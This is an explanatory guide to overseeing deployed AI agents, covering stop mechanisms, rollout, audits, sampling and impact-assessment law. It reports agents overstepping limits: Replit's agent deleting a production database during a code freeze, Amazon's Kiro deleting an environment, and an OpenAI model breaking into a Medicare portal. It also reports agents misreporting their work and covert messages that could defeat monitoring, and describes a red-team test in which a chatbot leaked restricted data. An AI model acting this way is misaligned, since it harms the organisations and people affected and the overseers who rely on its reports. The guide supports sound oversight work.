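Software should trigger the pause without waiting for a person. In the ten minutes a person might take to respond, the faulty agent would make another 13 small refunds and overpay by roughly €1,450. A false alarm does much less harm, because an hour's pause delays about 83 refunds. A full shutdown affects every customer for longer, so a person should normally make that decision.

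The stop should happen outside the agent. If the retailer cancels the agent's credentials at the payment system, no further payment can go out, whatever the agent does next. The deployer also has to define a safe state before it needs to stop the agent. For the refund agent, this might mean that no payments are leaving, that the software has listed every unfinished case, and that a clerk first helps customers whose replacement order the agent has already cancelled. The payment system should also refuse a second payment with the same case number, so that a clerk who finishes a case the agent had already paid doesn't pay the customer twice.

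A manual fallback needs enough people. Without the agent, two clerks working seven-hour shifts could properly check 280 refunds a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,720 a day. Keeping up would take 15 clerks, and the retailer automated refunds to avoid needing that many. A more realistic fallback is a simple program that pays small refunds once the warehouse has scanned the returned item and leaves the rest to clerks. It would be slower and less flexible than the agent, but it would keep most customers from waiting weeks. The retailer should test this fallback on a quiet day, because an untested one may not work when it is needed.

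### Gradual rollout

Deployers can limit the damage from unknown faults by restricting an agent to a few users, tools and systems at first. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did this with coding agents. By its account in IMDA's framework, it introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026.

In phase one, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The agents could plan and carry out tasks within a developer's environment, but they couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to tools. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a process for connecting agents to approved MCP servers from an isolated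 environment. It also had testers attack these safeguards.

Phase two was beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026. It extends the agents to developers in other agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the approved connections first, starting with the design tool Figma. After phase one, GovTech also changed its controls so that developers can let agents run some commands in an isolated part of their computer without asking each time. Developers also no longer need the complex setup that the first version required.

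GovTech doesn't report how many incidents it saw or what result would have stopped phase two. It built central logging while phase one was running. That was reasonable for agents confined to low-risk systems, but a retailer whose agent pays out money should have central logging ready before the agent starts running.

A trial also has to run long enough for rare faults to appear. Suppose a fault affects one refund in 1,000. If the retailer starts with 100 refunds a day, the trial needs about 3,000 refunds, or 30 days, for a 95% chance that the fault occurs even once, and someone still has to recognise it. A one-week trial would have about a 50% chance of missing it. At full volume, the same fault would affect two customers a day.

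### Two agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the US company Replit. By his account on the social network X, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back.

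Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never be possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Neither control was in place at the time of the deletion, and Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced. The case also shows why an operator should test the backup before believing an agent's report on the damage.

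People dispute what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to a Reuters story carried by WIXX, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The newspaper said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system that customers used for 13 hours. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times about two such outages: "The engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention." The employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

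Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a manual change. It also says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action and that users configure what it may do. If Amazon's account is right, Gardhouse and Oueslati greatly overstate the event when they describe it as a 13-hour regional outage.

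The two explanations of the cause are partly compatible. A role with too much access made the deletion possible, but the agent may still have chosen to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done it, but permissions that were harmless when careful engineers held them may not be harmless for an agent working through a problem alone. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that both a narrower role and a second person's check had been missing.

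### An intrusion that went unnoticed for weeks

In the third incident, an agent went beyond its task's intended limits while no one was watching. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. For one task, the model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that when the model had trouble finding these statistics, it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

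Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
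| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |

The first delay came from monitoring. OpenAI had records of the intrusion all along, but found it only by reviewing billions of past runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Logs can't help stop an intrusion if nobody examines them until after another incident, though they can still help explain it.

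OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. It then wrote to a public tip inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the response was "not good enough" and that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

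The first email was still incomplete after four weeks of checking. It mentioned no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement later in September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early warnings will contain mistakes like this, but the agency could have begun closing the hole weeks earlier with an incomplete account, as long as OpenAI sent corrections.

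OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the access was unauthorised and that the company handled its response badly. The company has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models work with stored copies of web pages. IT-Online reports that, by OpenAI's own assessment, its current monitoring would have detected the intrusion and paged staff for urgent review. One sign of improvement is Kwon's statement, reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), that live monitoring allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

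In November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of such incidents. The recommendations include having officials consider reporting deadlines but don't set any yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A deployer can set its own deadlines in the meantime. The retailer could keep a list of security contacts at its bank, couriers and software vendors, and decide who calls them if its agent does something in their systems that it shouldn't.

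### When agents of several organisations interact

Services Australia couldn't read the OpenAI agent's trace, withdraw its permissions or shut it down. Reid and colleagues argue that this loss of control is what changes when agents meet across organisational boundaries. They distinguish three kinds of setting by how much common governance a deployer can count on. The examples below apply their categories to the retailer:

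| Setting | Example | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The refund agent hands cases to the retailer's own fraud agent | Read both traces and stop either agent |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | The refund agent and sellers' agents settle returns on a marketplace | Stop its own agent, and ask for the other traces if the rules provide for it |
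| Open environment: no central authority | Customers send their own agents to claim refunds | Stop its own agent, and limit or refuse requests |

Even under singular governance, the retailer has to monitor the agents together. Suppose the refund agent asks the fraud agent to reconsider each rejected claim, and the fraud agent sends it back each time for more evidence. Each message may look correct on its own, even as the two agents exchange thousands of them and the customer waits. An alert on the number of steps per case would catch this, but only if both agents log their steps under the same case number.

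Other organisations' incentives can differ too. A seller's agent may try to push the cost of a return onto the retailer, and its operator may not want to stop it. Before joining the marketplace, the retailer should therefore secure access to traces, a contact who can halt the other agent and a deadline for reporting incidents. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to work out the limits of what they can monitor and control before deciding whether to deploy.

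They also warn of failures that can defeat monitoring. Agents could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, their communication could drift into forms people can't read, and problems could pile up faster than people can intervene. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on such failures, and note that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. For a refund agent, a surge in ordinary claims is probably the more immediate danger. If customers' agents can file a claim in seconds, the retailer might receive 20,000 a day instead of 2,000. An alarm with the same 5% rate of false flags would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, more than any realistic team of clerks could check.

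In an open environment, the retailer may not know whether a claim comes from a person or an agent, or whose agent it is. Reid and colleagues count standards for identifying agents among the infrastructure that is still missing. Until such standards exist, the retailer can limit how many claims each customer account may file, and hold payments on new accounts for a few days so clerks have time to respond to an alert.

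## How are agents audited after deployment?

An audit can find faults that set off no alarm, such as an ordinary-sized refund that broke the policy. IMDA recommends regular audits and continued testing after launch, but it lets the deployer decide how often to audit.

### The audit cycle

Software can do part of an audit every day. A person still has to decide what counts as a fault, read some of the traces and judge whether a repair worked. For the retailer, one cycle might look like this (illustrative):

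| Step | What it involves | Who does it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Turn the refund policy into rules that an auditor can check | A person, at launch and after every material change |
| Draw a sample | Pick traces at random within each risk group | Software draws it; a person reads the traces each week |
| Compare the agent's account with the log | Check that the agent did what its case notes claim | Software, daily, for amounts and dates; a person for the sampled traces |
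| Test permissions | Try to make the agent do something forbidden | Software repeats known attempts daily; a person invents new ones each quarter |
| Rerun fixed test cases | Put the same 200 old cases through a test copy of the agent | Software, daily and after each update; a person examines any changed results |
| Report findings | Name the broken rule, the cases, the owner and the deadline | A person, monthly, or at once if the fault is serious |
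| Verify repairs | Test the fault again, along with everything that worked before | A person who did not make the repair |

A criterion is useful only if the trace contains the facts needed to apply it. To check that a clerk approved every refund above €200 before payment, the auditor needs each refund's amount, approval time and payment time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log omits one field a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. Each check in the paper can therefore return comply, violate or undecidable. An auditor who finds 270 compliant refunds and 30 with no approval time shouldn't report a clean sample, because all 30 could be violations.

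Nian and colleagues want an auditor to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to lose. For example, if a clerk refuses a €210 refund and the agent then pays the customer €105 twice, the payment records show only two ordinary small refunds. Unless the trace includes the refusal, the auditor can't discover that the agent got around the limit.

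To judge how trustworthy the evidence is, they rank logs by resistance to tampering. The hash-chained log described earlier ranks second, below logs that also carry a digital signature, which lets an outside auditor verify them without relying on the retailer's own system. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay too small to justify leaving a log unprotected. Their evidence that most agent systems lack the basics is weaker. It includes 617 security findings in six open-source projects, but a security flaw doesn't necessarily mean that the record has a gap.

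*AgentAudit* (2026) describes software with ten modules, each of which scores one aspect of a finished trace, such as whether the agent selected the right tool. Because the modules use only the trace, the retailer could run similar checks on all 2,000 refunds overnight without affecting the agent. But these checks can't find an action that is missing from the trace.

### Comparing the agent's account with the log

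Suppose the refund agent writes in a case note that it looked at the customer's photo and confirmed the damage. The auditor should check whether the trace contains a tool call that opened the photo, because agents often describe their own work incorrectly.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files would have fit in each model's context at once. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, with the agent claiming a complete review in 409 runs and not mentioning the gap in 213. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents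 that had read every file.

A refund involves far fewer documents than the tasks in the experiment, so the refund agent may misreport less often. The finding matters more if the retailer has an AI agent do the auditing, because reading 300 traces and reporting on them is very similar to those tasks. A person should therefore confirm from the auditing agent's own log that it opened all 300.

Agents also misreport whether they finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the agent had recorded a success. This figure covers only two agent designs and excludes others that record success every time. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures that users described online, 679 reports (10.3%) concerned agents that had misstated their own actions.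 One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but claimed to have updated it. The 10.3% isn't an error rate, because people post mostly when something goes wrong.

An agent can get the right result and still misreport its work, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes. For example, a refund agent could pay the right amount but claim to have checked a photo it never opened. If the agent has to record its checks in fixed fields, such as "photo opened: yes", software can compare every entry with the agent's tool calls.

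### How many traces to read

Reading every trace would take 100 hours a day, so the auditor reads a sample. If a share p of refunds is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n refunds contains no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About one in 20 random samples of 300 traces would contain no errors even if 1% of the agent's traces, or 20 a day, had errors. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, not that it is zero. The rule of three gives the same bound by dividing 3 by the sample size. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 clean traces, which would take 150 hours to read at three minutes each.

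Even when a sample contains errors, it gives only an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If a sample of 300 contains three errors, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The sample is even less informative about large refunds. They make up 5% of the total, so a random sample of 300 contains only about 15. If all 15 are correct, up to 18% of large refunds could still be wrong. Auditors therefore divide the refunds into risk groups and sample each separately. The table compares two ways to read 300 traces, assuming the auditor finds no errors and the retailer loses the full amount of a wrong refund.

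| | 300 refunds at random | 150 large and 150 small |
|---|---|---|
| Large refunds in the sample | 15 | 150 |
| Upper bound on the error rate for large refunds | 18% | 2.0% |
| Loss per day at that rate | €7,200 | €790 |
| Small refunds in the sample | 285 | 150 |
| Upper bound on the error rate for small refunds | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Loss per day at that rate | €800 | €1,500 |

The same 15 hours of work rule out most of the costly possibilities if the auditor splits the sample. But the auditor must then weight the results. Suppose 6 of the 150 large refunds are wrong (4%) and 1 of the 150 small ones (0.67%). Dividing 7 errors by 300 gives 2.3%, which is far too high, because large refunds make up half the sample but only 5% of the total. The correct estimate is:

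0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.67% ≈ 0.8%

The auditor needs to sample refusals separately, since a sample of payments contains none. The auditor can also look at suspicious cases, such as customers with several refunds in a month, but should leave these cases out of the error rate because they aren't typical.

### Telling drift from chance

Suppose the auditor reads 300 small refunds every week and the normal error rate is 1%. The weekly count will average 3, but some weeks will have one error and others six, purely by chance. A control chart plots the counts against a limit that chance rarely exceeds, usually three standard deviations above the average:

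np + 3√(np(1 − p)) = 3 + 3√2.97 ≈ 8.2

If the error rate is stable, a week with nine or more errors would happen by chance only about once in five years, so such a week is a signal to look for a cause.

The chart detects sudden faults well. If the error rate jumped to 4%, the first week's sample would have about an 85% chance of exceeding the limit. Gradual drift is much harder to detect. If the rate rose slowly to 2%, each weekly sample would have only about a 15% chance of exceeding the limit, so the retailer would wait six or seven weeks on average for a signal. In the meantime, there would be 19 extra wrong refunds a day.

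The retailer can detect drift sooner by also charting the weekly number of alerts from the previous section's alarm, because the alarm covers all 14,000 of the week's refunds. This works even though most of the alerts are false. The alarm flags about 819 refunds a week, and chance rarely pushes that total above 900 or so. If the agent's error rate doubled, the average would rise to 938, and the first week's total would exceed the 900 mark nearly nine times out of ten. An unusual week of honest claims could also raise the total, so someone still has to read a sample to find the cause.

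The average and the limit should come from a period that an auditor has checked, and should stay fixed until someone approves new ones. If software recalculated them every month, slow drift would raise the limit along with the errors.

When live errors rise, rerunning a fixed set of test cases helps auditors locate the cause. If the agent handles these cases as well as before, the customers or the products have probably changed; if it does worse, the agent itself probably has. Agents can respond differently to the same input, so auditors should run each case several times, as IMDA advises for tests before launch.

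### Testing permissions: City Developments

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend periodic tests of any agent with significant authority, under both realistic and hostile conditions. The tester checks whether the agent keeps to its restrictions, waits for human approval and resists attempts to expand its powers.

City Developments, a Singapore property group, had the outside firm Knovel Engineering run a test like this on a chatbot that uses several agents to answer managers' questions about company data. According to the case study, *CityInsights*, the test took place before the chatbot went live, but a deployer could repeat it at any time afterwards.

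Knovel built a grid of seven user accounts and four areas of data, including property and finance. Some accounts had access to only part of the data. Testers logged in to these accounts and asked for figures from areas the accounts could not access. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

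The chatbot generally blocked direct requests for restricted data. In a fresh session, it also refused an indirect request, but it complied when a tester made the same request after several legitimate questions. A test that asked only one question per session would have missed this failure. The chatbot also sometimes leaked a figure by correcting a tester who had it slightly wrong.

City Developments then repaired the chatbot, and Knovel ran its tests again. The gap was gone, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached an answer, although it had given such explanations before the repair. The whole exercise, including the second round of tests, took about 50 hours of City Developments' time and 240 of Knovel's. The case study doesn't include the number of failed tests, so it is more useful as a description of a method than as a measure of how often the chatbot leaked data.

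Similarly, the refund agent should show customers only their own orders. A tester could log in as a customer, chat about a faulty kettle for a while, and then mention a neighbour's order with one detail wrong to see whether the agent corrects it. If the order database limits every query to the logged-in customer, the agent can't retrieve the neighbour's order, and the auditor mainly has to confirm that the limit is still in place.

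### Findings and repairs

If the auditor finds a fault, someone has to decide whether the agent can keep running while engineers fix the fault. Chandrasekhar and colleagues list the options as restricting the agent's permissions, reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it, and retiring it. The retailer could, for example, send every refund affected by the fault to a clerk until the repair has passed its tests.

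Auditors can verify a repair more efficiently by sampling only the cases the fault could have affected than by drawing another random sample of all cases. Suppose the agent had misread the 30-day limit, which caused 8 of the day's 20 errors, or 0.4% of all refunds. In a random sample, the auditor would need about 750 refunds without this error to be 95% confident that the repair had reduced its rate. But if only 40 refunds a day fall close enough to the limit to be affected, the error rate in that group was 20%. Fourteen correct refunds from the group would then be enough, because the chance of drawing them if the rate were still 20% is about 4% (0.8¹⁴). The auditor should also rerun all the fixed cases, since the repair may have broken something else, as one did at City Developments.

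### Who must be independent of whom

The auditor must be independent of the people who run the agent and of anyone whose bonus depends on its results. At the retailer, someone from finance could audit the customer service team's agent. The clerks who approve large refunds can't audit those refunds, because the audit also covers their approvals.

Independence matters at several points in the cycle:

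- The auditor should draw the sample, after the period under review has ended. If the operations team supplies the traces, it can leave out the embarrassing ones.
- The engineers who write the agent's instructions should not see all the test cases, or they may tune the agent to pass them.
- If software grades the traces, it should use a different model from the agent's, for the same reason that a monitor should.
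- The auditor should report to someone senior to the manager responsible for the agent.

The company being audited usually chooses and pays its outside auditor, so the auditor isn't automatically more independent than an employee. An auditor that hopes for a repeat contract may be reluctant to report bad news.

### Auditing an agent the deployer bought

If the retailer buys its agent, the vendor holds much of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers responsible for configuring it for their own use and protecting the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent. The vendor often runs that software in a purchased system, so the retailer can audit only the records its contract lets it see.

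The law firm Mayer Brown recommends, in Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), that contracts require logs good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and compare them with an authorised action profile. The profile sets out the agent's purpose, the systems it can access, and which actions are free, need approval or are prohibited. It can therefore double as a list of audit criteria. The retailer should also ask for:

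- full traces within a few days of a request, in a format its own software can read;
- notice before the vendor changes the model, the instructions or a tool, and a version number in every trace;
- a test copy, so the retailer can run its fixed cases before a change goes live;
- the right to show all of this to an outside auditor.

The retailer can't fully rely on the vendor to give notice of updates, because the vendor may depend on a model developer that changes the model without warning. Running the fixed cases daily offers some protection. The retailer should compare the results case by case as well as in total. If five cases that had always passed start to fail on the same day, something has probably changed, even though the score has dropped only from 190 to 185 out of 200.

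Even under a good contract, the retailer will rarely see the model's training data, the vendor's confidential instructions or the faults that other customers have reported. It can find out that the agent treats two similar complaints differently, but perhaps not why. The vendor may share its own audit report, but it will have chosen what the audit covered.

The retailer's own payment system, order database and email server still record everything the agent does in them, so an auditor can check whether each refund was correct even if the vendor withholds the agent's reasoning.

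### What happened when New York City required audits

The best evidence on mandatory audits of deployers comes from hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

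For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

Not all the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

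The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a published bad result could help someone sue the employer, so employers have a reason to publish only good ones.

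Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

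Much of this would apply to agents. A deployer could describe almost any agent as an assistant to its staff, so a law with a similar exemption would leave outsiders unable to tell who should have been audited. A public register of deployers that use agents for listed purposes would help, because outsiders could then tell when a required audit was missing. The Comptroller's review also suggests that a regulator needs staff to redo some of the auditors' work, preferably from the traces, as well as collect their reports.

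Access is likely to be a problem again. Most employers lease their hiring tools, and according to Wright and colleagues, neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's system or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach different conclusions.

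Agents also create difficulties the law didn't have to deal with. An impact ratio suits a tool that scores or selects applicants, but it can't detect when an agent emails the wrong person halfway through a task. If a vendor updates its agent every month, a yearly audit covers only one of every twelve versions.

### Certification and standards for agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting faults. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

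The certificate covers management and doesn't certify any particular agent. A retailer could hold one whether its agent gets 1% or 3% of refunds wrong, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The certificate also doesn't prove that the retailer complies with the AI Act. It can still help a buyer choose a vendor, since a company with no process for recording and correcting faults is unlikely to handle a customer's audit findings well. The buyer should check that the certificate's scope includes the product on offer, and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted.

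Standards specific to agents are at an earlier stage. According to Mayer Brown, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In Singapore, deployers can have specialist firms test their systems in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where the City Developments test took place. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) also includes tests of agents for financial accounting and hiring.

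A sandbox test examines an actual system, while certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone to do so. But the test results apply to only one version of the system, and the deployer helps choose which risks are tested. City Developments, for example, identified several risks and had Knovel test three of them. A buyer reading a test report should ask which model version the testers used, how many cases they ran and how many failed.

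## When and how is an impact assessment repeated?

Like a test report, an impact assessment covers only one version of a system. If the vendor adds a tool to the agent a week after the assessment is signed, the assessment may no longer be accurate. Some laws specify when a deployer must reassess the risks, but they leave much of the judgment to the deployer.

### Legal duties to reassess

| Rule | Who must assess | When they must repeat it | Status |
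|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | When part of the assessment has changed or is out of date | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | At least when the risk changes | Has applied since May 2018 |
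| California's privacy regulations | Businesses above a certain size that use personal data in listed ways | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | In effect since January 2026, with until the end of 2027 to assess older processing |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | On a schedule, and when a system's functions or scope change | Revised in June 2025; older systems had until June 2026 to comply |
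| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Periodically, on a schedule the agency sets | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them. The deployer also describes its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Few private companies have to do this. The retailer would need an assessment for an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments,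 because that involves credit scoring, but not for an agent that screens job applicants.

A deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that something in it has changed. A deployer that doesn't follow its vendor's updates may never notice such a change. In similar cases, a deployer can also rely on an assessment the provider has already made. This saves work, but the provider is unlikely to know the deployer's customers.

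The GDPR matters more for the refund agent because it applies whatever the agent's purpose. In a data protection impact assessment, the organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. UK law imposes the same duties.

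Under California's definition, which is the most precise, a change is material if it creates a new harm, makes a known harm worse or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. California's listed uses of data include automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, and any use of sensitive information. The contents of a person's email count as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient.

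A Californian business must assess a new use of this kind before it begins. If the business makes a material change to an existing use, it has up to 45 days after the change to assess it. The refund agent would make 90,000 payments in that time, so a deployer that waits for the deadline would mostly be documenting effects that have already happened.

Canadian departments answer about 100 questions in an online form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter safeguards, and at levels three and four a person must make the final decision. Reassessment therefore matters more than under most of the other rules. If a department widens a system's scope and the new answers move it from level two to level three, the department can no longer let the system make the final decision.

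M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The impact assessment must include a plan for reassessment, the result of an independent review within the agency, and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not meet the memorandum's minimum practices by the deadline, unless a senior official had granted a waiver.

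### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 law would have set the strictest timetable for private deployers, but the state abandoned it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Colorado decided in August 2025 to postpone the law's start from February to June 2026. A work group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates proposed a replacement in March 2026. In April, the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had brought against the 2024 law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May.

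The new Act drops the impact assessments, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the general duty of reasonable care. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and accepted comments until at least 26 October.

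If the retailer used its recruitment agent in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants about the agent beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to give them a plain-language explanation of the decision and the agent's part in it. The applicant could correct inaccurate data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The retailer would also have to keep compliance records for at least three years. The refund agent would fall outside the Act, which excludes low-stakes and routine decisions.

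Colorado's Act keeps part of the old change trigger as a duty on developers, who must tell deployers about material updates and keep records of versions and changes. A deployer will therefore learn that its agent has changed, but the Act doesn't require the deployer to reassess it.

Industry and later the White House objected mainly to the breadth of the original obligations. Polis too had reservations when he signed the 2024 law, about its complexity and about each state writing its own rules. These objections have some merit, because a yearly assessment costs about the same whether or not anything has changed, and a rejected applicant gets more immediate use from an explanation than from an assessment in the company's files.

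Supporters of the original law, including consumer and labour groups, wanted companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new Act does little to achieve this, because its notices and reviews each cover one person, and a gap between groups can't be detected from a single rejection.

The new Act still gives deployers a financial reason to look for such gaps. They can still be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for their own share of the fault, and a contract can't shift that liability to the developer. But a company that finds a gap also creates evidence against itself, which gave employers in New York City one reason to keep bad audits private. A legal duty to assess requires companies to look anyway. Nobody knows how well Colorado's version of that duty would have worked, since no deployer ever had to comply with it.

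### Reassessment after launch: Meta's Muse

No UK law requires a general impact assessment for agents, but UK regulators have asked for something similar under existing law. Their main case so far is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse can shop, book travel and send emails. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet have agreed to give it easier access to their apps and websites. According to Meta, Muse can't buy anything or send an email without the user's approval, and a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions.

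The four regulators in the DRCF had prepared for such a launch. On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. Their letter asking firms to check later product changes against the law followed on 16 November. DRCF (2026) lists the Chancellor among the letter's recipients. According to Legal 500, the regulators also want to hear early from businesses considering a commercial relationship with an agent's provider, so the letter concerns the retailers as well as Meta.

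Two regulators then arranged to keep watching Muse after its launch. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said in the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO will use it to examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. The competition authority, the CMA, had persuaded Meta to make its consumer terms fairer. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* quotes Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, as saying the CMA now needed to examine "how Muse actually works in practice".

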